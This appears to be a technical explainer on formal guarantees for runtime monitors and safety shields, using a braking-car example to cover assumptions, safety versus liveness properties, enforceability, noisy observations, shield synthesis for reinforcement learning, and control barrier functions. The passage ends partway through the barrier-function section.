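# Formal safety guarantees for rule-based runtime monitors and safety shields, and the assumptions behind them

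## What runtime monitors and safety shields are, and what a guarantee about them says

A runtime monitor observes a running system and reports whether a stated rule holds. A safety shield also intervenes, letting an agent's safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones before they take effect. Engineers add monitors and shields to aircraft, cars and robots whose main controller is too complicated to check completely in advance. Some come with a mathematical proof that the protected system never reaches a catastrophic state. Every such proof relies on assumptions, for example about how fast the brakes work or how accurate the sensors are, and does not apply if any of them is false.

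### A car, an obstacle and a threshold

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it takes four seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it travels 40 m. In general, a car with speed v and deceleration b travels v²/(2b) before stopping. A monitor measures the distance to the obstacle and applies the brakes fully when that distance falls to 40 m.

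The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that suffices to predict what it can do next, here the distance and the speed. An *action* is anything the controller can choose at a given moment, such as accelerating, coasting or braking. An *unsafe state* is one that counts as the failure itself, which for the car means distance zero with the speed still above zero. A car that stops exactly at the obstacle has touched it without hitting it, so 40 m leaves no margin. A *run* is one complete history of states. The *threshold* is the fixed value of a measured quantity at which the monitor raises an alarm or intervenes, here 40 m. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) uses the term "explicit monitors" for rules like this one, which define the acceptable states by an inequality.

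A vehicle that has not yet collided may already be unable to avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that break no rule now from the smaller *recoverable set*, the states from which the vehicle can avoid breaking any rule forever. For the braking car, the recoverable set consists of the states whose distance is at least v²/(2b). The paper derives the same curve for a vehicle whose maximum deceleration is one unit, where the highest recoverable speed at distance d is √(2d). A fixed threshold approximates this curve poorly. At 10 m/s the car needs only 10 m to stop, but the monitor still brakes at 40 m.

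### Monitor, shield and runtime assurance

Runtime verification is the field that checks programs while they run. In Leucker's overview of the field, the simplest monitor outputs yes or no, depending on whether the current execution satisfies a given property. A more elaborate monitor can output a probability. Software usually generates the monitor from a formal specification.

Much of the work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some of its errors can cause harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of fitting a shield. A post-shield sits between the agent and its environment and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If the car's software selects acceleration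 at 40 m, a post-shield substitutes braking, whereas a pre-shield would have left acceleration off the list.

*Runtime assurance* is an architecture in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted main controller and, when it intervenes, hands control to a simple, verified *backup controller*. In the car, the backup controller is the rule "brake fully until the car stands still", so the braking monitor is a very small runtime assurance system. The proof does not depend on whether the main controller is a human driver or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions of runtime assurance, because an engineer can replace the main controller with a more complicated one without repeating the safety verification.

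These terms are used inconsistently, which can mislead. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), a "shield" in robotics is a filter that changes a proposed action as little as possible. In formal methods, it may be a controller synthesised automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for stating what holds always or eventually. A "supervisor" in robotics comes with a verified fallback, but in work on large AI models the word often means a second model that criticises the first one's output. That kind of critic carries no certificate, even though it is called a supervisor.

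### Detecting, preventing, recovering

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The recorded cockpit warnings and the instructor's radio calls from another aircraft were correct, but the unconscious pilot could not respond to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

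In the cockpit, the voice provided detection and the pull-up provided prevention. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) makes the same division for vehicle emergency braking systems. The system alerts the driver in a collision warning phase, and the emergency braking phase starts when it demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². Runtime verification in Leucker's sense stops at detection, since the monitor registers a violation and the program typically continues as before. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states the consequence: "Detection alone cannot prevent harm".

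A monitor whose rule is "the car never hits the obstacle" can give a correct verdict at the moment of impact, when it is too late to prevent it. To prevent the impact, the monitor has to check a condition that fails earlier, which is the purpose of the distance threshold.

The meaning of "recovery" is less settled. *Runtime Failure Prevention and Reaction* classes it among "healing" techniques, which start after the system has behaved badly and can return it to a correct state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places it earlier, when the system is at risk but has not yet failed, so the F-16's pull-up also counts as a recovery in this sense. Neither kind of recovery can undo a crash, so for catastrophic failures a useful guarantee has to be about prevention, and the backup controller has to act before the system reaches the unsafe state.

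### The form of a guarantee

Proofs that a monitor or shield prevents failure share one form. With A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions, the theorem is

$$A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no run reaches an unsafe state.}$$

This is a *conditional guarantee*. If one assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't establish whether the car will stop in time.

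Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, split the reasoning into two steps. The first is to show, by a proof or an equivalent computation, that a mathematical model has some property. The second is to apply that property to a physical system in its surroundings, which is valid only if the assumptions connecting the model to the system hold. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, similarly describe a rigorous guarantee as a limited claim that a given system, in stated circumstances, avoids a given kind of disaster. They think critics misread this claim when they complain that it promises an impossible "absolute safety".

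The assumptions differ from proof to proof, but the same kinds recur. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which deals with test environments for AI systems, lists assumptions about dynamics, sensing, timing, authority over the actuators and correct implementation. Assumptions about thresholds should be listed separately, because *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes incorrect thresholds among the ways monitors fail.

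| Assumption | In general | For the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model includes every starting state and condition that occurs in operation | The obstacle stands still and is more than 40 m away at the start; the speed never exceeds 20 m/s; the road always allows 5 m/s² |
| Observation | The monitor's inputs match the true state, within a stated error | The measured distance is the true distance |
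| Timing | Checks are frequent enough and the reaction fast enough | Full braking begins at the instant the distance reaches 40 m |
| Threshold | Its value leaves the backup controller enough room | 40 m is never less than the distance the car needs |
| Backup | The backup controller avoids every unsafe state from wherever it takes over | The brakes work, and nothing releases them before the car has stopped |
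| Implementation | Code and hardware match the design in the proof | The installed software really brakes at 40 m |

The claim that 40 m is enough depends on every entry in the right-hand column. The rows are not independent, because a larger threshold can compensate for a slow reaction or a wet road.

Proving one row can leave the others unproven. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) built a monitor for robots that work beside people and wrote its logic in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the program itself. This covers much of the implementation row. The measurements and thresholds come from outside, through an interface and a separate configuration, so a wrong distance or a badly chosen limit goes directly into the verified logic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that calibrating an empirical threshold does not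 turn it into a formal guarantee. *CIPS* (2026), which concerns how long a system can safely go between checks, observes that monitoring and enforcement methods typically assume idealised, instantaneous or fixed-rate checks.

Papers state some of these assumptions more often than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they assigned to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Yet according to the research overview *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, the typical difficulty in monitoring is that the system's precise state cannot be observed. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted, but say that page limits or their own search terms may explain part of the gap. The percentages are therefore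 better evidence of what papers state than of what deployed systems lack.

### Never, rarely, and not so far

"No run reaches an unsafe state" is a claim about every possible run. People easily confuse it with a bound on the probability of failure or with a record of tests without failures.

Hsu and colleagues write the universal version as a condition on the state x at every time step k, where F is the set of unsafe states:

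$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and for every disturbance in a bounded set } D.$$

For the car, D might contain every road surface on which the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² or more. The word "never" in the guarantee covers only those surfaces. The car may well crash on an icy road outside D, and that would not contradict the theorem.

The probabilistic version replaces the bounded set with a distribution over disturbances and allows a failure probability δ:

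$$P(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \ge 0) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Gopinath (2026) argues in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a probabilistic guarantee is a different claim, which needs a stated probability model and risk threshold. Suppose the brakes fail to reach 5 m/s² on one in 1,000 approaches, and every other assumption in the table holds. The chance of a collision is then at most 0.1% per approach. The guarantee therefore allows an occasional collision even when all its assumptions are true. Over 1,000 independent approaches, the chance of at least one collision could be as high as 63%.

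The meaning of a guarantee also depends on whether its bound applies to a whole run or to a single decision. In a toy example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps. At each step it can choose a harmless action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1, and the designer wants a total risk of no more than 0.1. Their probabilistic shield permits an action if the safest possible continuation would keep the risk from that point on within the limit. It therefore permits the risky action at every step, and an agent that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this downside but prefer their rule to one that also counts risks the agent has already survived, because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

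A test record covers only what happened during the test, while a proof covers everything the model allows. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone learned to deliver packages while a second drone shared the airspace. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to collide. The shielded learner had no collisions over roughly 120,000 training steps, while an unshielded learner had to experience collisions to learn good behaviour. The proof also covers manoeuvres by the second drone that are possible in the model but never came up in training. The training run tested the actual software, but it was a weak check on the model assumption because the agent trained in the same kind of simulated grid that the model describes. The upper limit that a clean record can place on the failure rate depends on the number of trials and on how the testers chose them.

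A single failure can be more informative than a long clean record. If a car with a proved braking monitor hits the obstacle, and the proof contains no error, at least one assumption was false on that run, and investigators can check the assumptions in the table row by row. If the guarantee were only a probability bound, the same collision might be the one approach in a thousand that the bound allows to fail, even with every assumption true.

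## Which failures a monitor can prevent in principle

A monitor can do much more to enforce "the car never hits the obstacle" than "the car eventually reaches its destination". A collision happens at a particular moment, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo it. But a car on an endless detour could still turn round at any point and reach its destination, so there is no moment at which it has definitely failed to arrive.

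### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. The exact definition uses *prefixes*, the finite beginnings of a run. Let P be the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside it has a prefix that no continuation τ can repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P \text{ for every } \tau,$$

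where σ≤i stands for the first i steps of σ. For the car, this prefix ends at the impact. "No run reaches an unsafe state" is always a safety property, because a run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps.

A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Every prefix of a run has some continuation that satisfies the requirement, so no prefix violates it. With a deadline, a prefix can be a violation. "The car arrives within an hour" is therefore a safety property, because a car still on the road after 61 minutes has already violated it. "Arrive without hitting anything" combines the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

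### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a forbidden one. For example, such a monitor can enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file. It only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if so, halt the program at the next attempt to send.

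Schneider proved that monitors of this kind enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to depend on that run alone. "No secret leaks out" doesn't qualify, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs with a different secret. The monitor also can't observe future steps, so it has to stop a run whose prefix breaks the rule, even if later steps might satisfy it, because the program could end there. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, because the monitor halts the program at a prefix that no continuation can repair. "The car eventually arrives" doesn't meet them. The monitor would have to stop every car before it set off, because a car that hasn't arrived hasn't yet satisfied the rule.

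Halting only removes runs, and removing runs cannot break a safety property. Schneider concludes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, although it stops some harmless runs. The fixed 40 m braking threshold is such a rule, since it is overcautious for a slow car. In the extreme case, the monitor halts every run at the first step, which is safe but leaves the system unable to do anything useful.

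### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor is *sound* if no violating run gets past it, and *complete* if it leaves every acceptable run alone. A monitor that halts every run is sound but very incomplete. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), which calls completeness "transparency", studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. Some can suppress a single action and let the program continue, and others can insert actions of their own. An *edit automaton* can do both.

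Whether these extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it has to pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next one, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then even an edit automaton enforces exactly the safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some bad prefix has a good continuation. The monitor has to alter the prefix in case the program stops there, but then it can no longer pass the good continuation through unchanged.

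A monitor that can withhold actions can enforce many more rules than one that can only halt the program. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a customer who takes apples must pay for them. Halting the program at "take" would block honest sales, and letting "take" through could leave the apples unpaid for. Their edit automaton withholds "take" until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If another action comes instead, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the sale. The same method enforces any computable rule on finite runs, because the monitor can withhold everything until the whole sequence is acceptable.

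Programs such as web servers may run indefinitely. For these, withholding actions until the run so far is acceptable works only if a good run keeps reaching such points. Otherwise the monitor would withhold some actions forever. In a later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker identified a class they call infinite renewal properties, for which they could construct edit automata. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

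This gain is of little use for a moving vehicle. A shop can delay a sale until the money arrives, but a car keeps moving while a monitor holds back a steering command. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) rules out halting, suppressing and buffering for reactive hardware because the hardware has to produce an output at every step without delay. The paper's shield, whose construction is described in the next section, substitutes a different output at the same step. Schneider had already noted that his analysis is materially the same if the monitor substitutes an acceptable step instead of halting.

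In *Runtime Consultants*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) describe both enforcement monitors and shields as fundamentally limited to safety properties. This is right for systems that must act at every step, but too strong for monitors in general, given the result on infinite renewal. The limit matters little for preventing catastrophes, because the failures in question violate safety properties.

### Questions that no observation settles

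Reporting violations is easier than enforcing a property, but a monitor that only reports still cannot settle some questions. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) builds on the standard scheme, in which a monitor has three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. For "the car never hits the obstacle", the verdict stays "unknown" throughout a safe drive and becomes "false" at impact. It cannot become "true" as long as a collision remains possible. The absence of an alarm therefore means only that no violation has occurred yet.

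In the classical sense, a property is *monitorable* if every prefix has some continuation after which the monitor can return "true" or "false". All safety properties are monitorable. If some continuation of a prefix violates the property, the monitor can reach "false", and if none does, the verdict is already "true". "The car eventually arrives" is also monitorable, because the verdict is "true" once the car arrives, but no halting monitor can enforce this property.

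"The distance sensor delivers a reading infinitely often" is not monitorable, because a sensor that has delivered a million readings could still fail permanently, and one that has been silent for a week could still restart and never stop. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) discusses this kind of property and uses the established term "ugly" for a prefix after which no further observation can produce a verdict, which is true of every prefix here. An engineer would instead require a reading at least every tenth of a second, which is a safety property.

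Some rules can be monitored only in part, such as "the first reading is on time, and readings arrive infinitely often". A late first reading violates this rule at once, but if the first reading is on time, no later observation can settle whether the rule holds. Ferguson and colleagues call such a property weakly monitorable, because at least one prefix is not ugly, and note that it can still be worth monitoring.

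### Why a correct verdict can come too late

Monitorability requires only that a monitor can reach a verdict, which may come too late to prevent a violation. For such cases, Fisman and Sudit propose a "runtime consultant" that recommends next actions before any violation. They don't assume that anyone follows its advice, so the consultant cannot guarantee prevention by itself.

Schneider found the same gap in his own result. Every rule that a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the user still waits past the limit. A halting monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is measured in program steps instead, because halting the program stops the count.

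Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. The rule is enforceable.
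- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three clock ticks without a delivery, nothing is wrong yet. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. The rule is not enforceable.

Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but whether a monitor can enforce them depends on which action completes the violation. Under the stricter notion of safety that Basin and colleagues define, every violating run must have a prefix that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an action the monitor can observe but not prevent. They also show that an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable for rules described by finite automata, but that no such algorithm exists for the richer class of context-free languages.

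A collision resembles the missed delivery in that the car's own motion completes it, and no monitor can veto that motion. For a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², a rule that triggers braking on contact is too late to prevent the collision, and one that triggers it 30 m from the obstacle still leaves an impact speed of √(20² − 2 · 5 · 30) = 10 m/s. The useful rule is therefore "stay inside the recoverable set". A car leaves that set because its controller keeps accelerating or coasting when it should brake, and a monitor can override those actions. By Schneider's point about stricter rules, enforcing this rule also enforces "never hit the obstacle".

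Prevention therefore needs a warning sign before the unsafe state and an action that can still help once the sign appears. (How early the sign must appear depends on the reaction time, which a later section covers.) Either can be missing. The F-16's cockpit warnings came early enough, but the unconscious pilot could not act on them. If a tyre bursts and no sensor registers any change beforehand, no rule about the sensor readings can trigger the brakes before the burst, even if the brakes work perfectly.

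### Histories that look the same

So far the monitor has had perfect information about the past. Suppose instead that two histories produce the same observations. One ends safely without intervention, and the other ends in a crash unless the monitor intervenes now. The monitor's decision depends only on the observations, so it is the same in both cases. If the monitor intervenes, it interrupts a safe run and is incomplete; otherwise it misses a failure and is unsound.

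Randomising does not help when a safe run and a dangerous run produce the same observations. A monitor that intervenes with probability q interrupts the safe run with probability q and misses the dangerous one with probability 1 − q, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Faster computers and verified code do not help either. The engineer needs an observation that distinguishes the two runs, and waiting for one leaves less time to intervene. The same trade-off applies to a shield that observes only part of the state.

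Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop, and has a distance sensor with an error of up to 2 m. A reading of 41 m could mean a true distance of 39 m, from which the car can no longer stop, or one of 43 m, which leaves 3 m to spare. To be sound, the monitor has to brake when the reading falls to 42 m, the highest reading that a true distance of 40 m can produce. It will therefore sometimes brake with 44 m left, 4 m earlier than necessary. This is a small drawback here, but it grows with the range of situations that the sensor cannot distinguish.

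A monitor can also miss a failure because information is missing. Ferrando and Malvone point out that standard runtime verification treats a fact missing from the record as false. In their test case, a simulated rover inspects waste barrels at a nuclear facility, and a barrel may have a cut or only a rust stain. If no cut appears in the record, a standard monitor treats the barrel as uncut, even if the camera could not have shown a cut. They therefore record "true" and "false" explicitly, so that a fact recorded as neither stays unknown, and they group together facts that the monitor cannot distinguish. If the camera cannot tell cuts from stains, a rule that never misses a cut has to react to every stain.

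Ferguson and colleagues show how to adjust a rule when the errors have a known limit. Their framework covers repeated, lost, reordered and corrupted messages, and they work out one case of corruption in full. Suppose an unsafe condition consists of at least k danger readings, and the channel may have corrupted up to l readings in either direction. With k = 3 and l = 1, the possibilities are:

| Danger readings received | Possible true number | At least three? |
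| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | No |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | Undecided |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | Undecided |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | Yes |

An alarm at k + l = 4 received readings is never false. Ferguson and colleagues prove that this is the most sensitive rule with that property, so any rule that fires earlier will sometimes give a false alarm. In this setting a "sound" rule is one whose alarms are always justified, which is almost the reverse of soundness for a monitor that must prevent failures. The rule at four can miss three real danger readings. A monitor that must never miss them has to react at k − l = 2, because another theorem in the same paper shows that fewer than two received readings mean there were fewer than three real ones. With two or three received readings, the monitor cannot tell whether there were at least three real ones.

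The limit l is itself a demanding assumption because it covers the whole history received so far. A sensor that delivers ten readings a second and corrupts one in 1,000 produces about 36 corrupted readings an hour. With l = 36, even if the record shows no danger readings, three real ones could have occurred, so the monitor that must never miss them would have to sound the alarm permanently. Counting within a short window keeps l small, but then the limit has to hold in every window.

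A second channel can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two channels deliver the same three distinct readings in the same order. The first channel may have swapped two neighbouring readings, and the second may have corrupted one reading. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the first two readings are then correct. If the first channel had swapped two of the three, both would be in the wrong place, and the second channel could not match them because it can get only one reading wrong. The third reading stays uncertain because the first channel might have swapped it with the fourth.

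## How a shield is computed and why it is safe in its model

To enforce "stay inside the recoverable set", an engineer first has to compute that set. The braking car has a formula for it, but most systems don't. If the model has finitely many states and actions, an algorithm can find the set by solving a game between the agent and its environment, which stands for everything the agent does not control, such as the grip of the road. In this *safety game*, the agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state and wins otherwise, even if it achieves nothing. The environment is treated as an opponent so that the solution covers every sequence of events the model allows, including unlikely ones.

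### A game with six states

Suppose the model distinguishes only two distances, far and near, and two speeds, slow and fast. These four combinations, plus "stopped" and "crash", make six states. At each step the agent accelerates, coasts or brakes. The environment then determines whether the road is dry or wet, which affects only braking. A stopped car stays where it is, and a crash is final.

| State | Accelerate | Coast | Brake, dry road | Brake, wet road |
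| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far, slow | Far, fast | Near, slow | Stopped | Stopped |
| Far, fast | Near, fast | Near, fast | Near, slow | Near, fast |
| Near, slow | Crash | Crash | Stopped | Stopped |
| Near, fast | Crash | Crash | Stopped | Crash |

The standard algorithm, which Könighofer and colleagues describe, works backwards from failure. It starts with the set F of unsafe states. In each round it adds every state in which the environment has a bad reply to each of the agent's actions, where a bad reply leads to a state already in the set. With δ(s, a, e) for the state that follows s after action a and reply e,

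$$D_0 = F, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_i \,\}.$$

Here D₀ contains only the crash. In the first round the algorithm adds "near, fast", because accelerating or coasting leads to a crash, and so does braking if the road is wet. It does not add "near, slow", since braking stops a slow car on either surface. In the second round it adds "far, fast", from which every action can lead to "near, fast". The third round adds nothing, because a slow car far from the obstacle can still coast or brake safely. The set has reached a *fixed point*, meaning further rounds would not change it, so the algorithm stops.

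The three remaining states, "stopped", "far, slow" and "near, slow", form the *winning region* W. This is the largest recoverable set that any backup controller could have in this model. "Far, fast" is outside W, although the crash is still two steps away and braking on a dry road would prevent it. The environment could choose a wet road twice in a row, and the algorithm ignores how unlikely that is.

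If the engineer deletes the wet-road column, the algorithm marks only the crash itself. The shield would then let the car approach the obstacle fast and brake at the last step. The algorithm works correctly with or without the column, which is why *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026) treats an accurate model of the world as the method's central assumption.

### The actions that remain

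Inside the winning region, the shield permits an action only if every reply leads back into the region:

$$\xi(s) = \{\, a : \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e \,\}.$$

A slow car far away may coast or brake, but not accelerate. A slow car near the obstacle must brake. This table of permitted actions is the *maximally permissive strategy*. It contains every action that a strategy that guarantees safety could use, because any other action lets the environment reach a state from which it can force a crash.

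The agent can combine the permitted actions in any order and stay safe. Such a table would not be enough for a liveness property such as "the car eventually arrives".

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) derives both ways of fitting a shield from this one strategy. The *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) construction of a pre-shield simply outputs ξ(s) as the agent's list of options. A post-shield receives the agent's choice a and outputs

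$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \xi(s), \\ a' & \text{otherwise, for some } a' \in \xi(s). \end{cases}$$

Any permitted action a′ can safely replace the blocked one. If a slow car far away tries to accelerate, the post-shield can substitute coasting or braking. Coasting is usually better because the car still makes progress.

### The proof

The proof that the shielded car never crashes uses induction over the steps of a run, whose successive states are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

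1. The run starts in the winning region, so s₀ ∈ W. This is an assumption.
2. Suppose sₖ ∈ W. Then ξ(sₖ) contains at least one action. If it were empty, the environment would have a bad reply to every action, and the algorithm would have added sₖ to the dangerous states before stopping.
3. The shield lets through only actions from ξ(sₖ). By the definition of ξ, the next state sₖ₊₁ is in W whatever the environment does.
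4. So every state of the run is in W. Since W contains no unsafe state, no run reaches one.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds for any main controller. But its third step relies heavily on the model. It requires that the real next state is one of those listed in the table, that the shield has read the current state correctly, and that the shield acts at every time step. If any of these conditions does not hold even once, the induction fails, and the proof no longer covers that time step or any later one.

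*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the dependence on the model explicit. Whenever the environment does something the model rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", from which the agent automatically wins. The theorem then no longer restricts what the agent may do. The alternative would be to demand safety against behaviour about which the model contains no information.

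### Shields for learning agents

The same paper brought shields to reinforcement learning and uses a 100-litre hot-water tank as a worked example. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent must learn how to save energy because it is not told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

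The game for this tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, and at low levels it keeps the valve open until the tank contains at least 4 litres. Both thresholds come from solving the game, not from an engineer, and they are easy to check by hand. A valve opened at 93 litres can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it may close again, which brings the level to at most 99. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank can lose 3 × 1 = 3 litres before the valve may open again, which leaves at least 1. An upper threshold of 95 litres might look plausible, but it would allow the level to reach 101 litres, more than the tank's capacity of 100.

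Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far in which allowing the action would create a positive probability of failure that no later choice could remove. That environment need not be the real one, so a shield with a vague model blocks many actions that are harmless in practice, yet is still minimally interfering in the theorem's sense.

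Where the shield sits affects learning more than it affects safety. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including one that has finished training, but the designer must decide what reward to record for an action that the agent chose and the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

- Punish the rejected action. The agent then tends to avoid it, although nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.
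- Credit the rejected action with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because choosing them works out fine.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. Removing it because the agent seems to have learned to be safe gives up the guarantee.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield of this kind on an agent that had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent was caught repeatedly throughout training and earned little reward, so here the shield improved performance as well as safety. Their software can also permit a small risk, which makes the shield probabilistic. In states outside the winning region, where ξ(s) is empty, it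 allows only the least risky actions available. This is a sensible fallback, but the induction does not guarantee safety in those states.

### Handing control back

Bloem and colleagues designed the first shields for hardware, where the circuit is probably correct and errors are rare. They therefore wanted a shield to correct an error and then quickly stop interfering, which is harder than blocking the error.

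One of their examples is a traffic-light controller for a highway and a farm road. Two of its rules are that the lights must never both be green, and that both must be red before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose both lights are red and a faulty controller turns both green. The shield could show green on the farm road only. If the controller's next output is green for the highway, the shield has to overrule it again, because both lights must be red in between. If the shield had kept both lights red instead, it could have passed that next output through unchanged. Both corrections are safe, but the first makes the shield interfere for two steps instead of one.

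A *k-stabilizing shield* guarantees that after an error its output differs from the circuit's for at most k steps in a row. To synthesise one, Bloem and colleagues build a larger game whose states also record whether the shield is deviating. An output such as "both green" doesn't show which permitted output a correct circuit would have given, so the construction tracks all the possibilities until later outputs narrow them down. The tool starts with k = 1, which is enough for the traffic light, and raises k until the game has a solution.

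If a second error occurs during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the safety rules but no longer limits how far it deviates from the circuit's outputs. The number k therefore sets a guarantee about interference, and the safety guarantee doesn't depend on k.

For some specifications no k works, because an unlucky sequence of outputs could prolong the deviation forever. *Admissible shields*, a later variant, handle these cases. Where the recovery time can be bounded, an admissible shield achieves the smallest bound. Elsewhere it picks the correction that allows the earliest recovery if the following inputs and outputs are favourable. The safety rules hold either way.

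Even a short deviation can have a longer effect on the circuit's internal state. In another test, an arbiter that shares a data bus among several components started a transfer too early, and the shield suppressed the start signal. For the next three steps, the arbiter's internal counter ran as if the transfer had begun. A reinforcement-learning agent is less prone to this problem if it observes the actual state after every step.

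### Barrier functions

A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so a table can't list every state of its game. Control engineers instead describe the safe set with a *barrier function* h, which is zero or positive on the set and negative outside it. To check whether an action keeps the car in W, the shield checks how fast the action would make h fall.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the oldest answer to Nagumo in the 1940s. A system that starts in the set never leaves it if and only if h is not decreasing wherever h = 0. This result requires h to have a non-zero slope on the boundary. For example, the set of all x ≤ 0 can be described by h = −x³, which has zero slope at x = 0. A point moving to the right at constant speed passes the test there, because the rate of change of h is zero, but it still leaves the set.

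Nagumo's condition restricts the system only at the boundary. Ames and colleagues use a condition that applies throughout the set. At every state x there must be a control u with

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. Far inside the set, h may then fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

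To see why this keeps the system in the set, multiply h by e^{γt}. The condition ḣ ≥ −γh means that the product never decreases, so

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If h is above zero at the start of a run, it therefore stays above zero throughout. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) build their theory in *Characterizing Safety* on a comparison of this kind, which lets them drop the requirement about the slope.

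Given a valid h, the filter takes the main controller's proposed control and outputs the closest control that satisfies the condition. If the proposed control already satisfies the condition, the filter outputs it unchanged.

### A barrier function for the braking car

The hard part is finding h. The distance d itself does not work, because d falls at rate v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant. Ames and colleagues give a recipe that starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking. From each state, follow the manoeuvre in the model and record the smallest margin that occurs. For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle, and full braking uses up v²/(2b) of it, so

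$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

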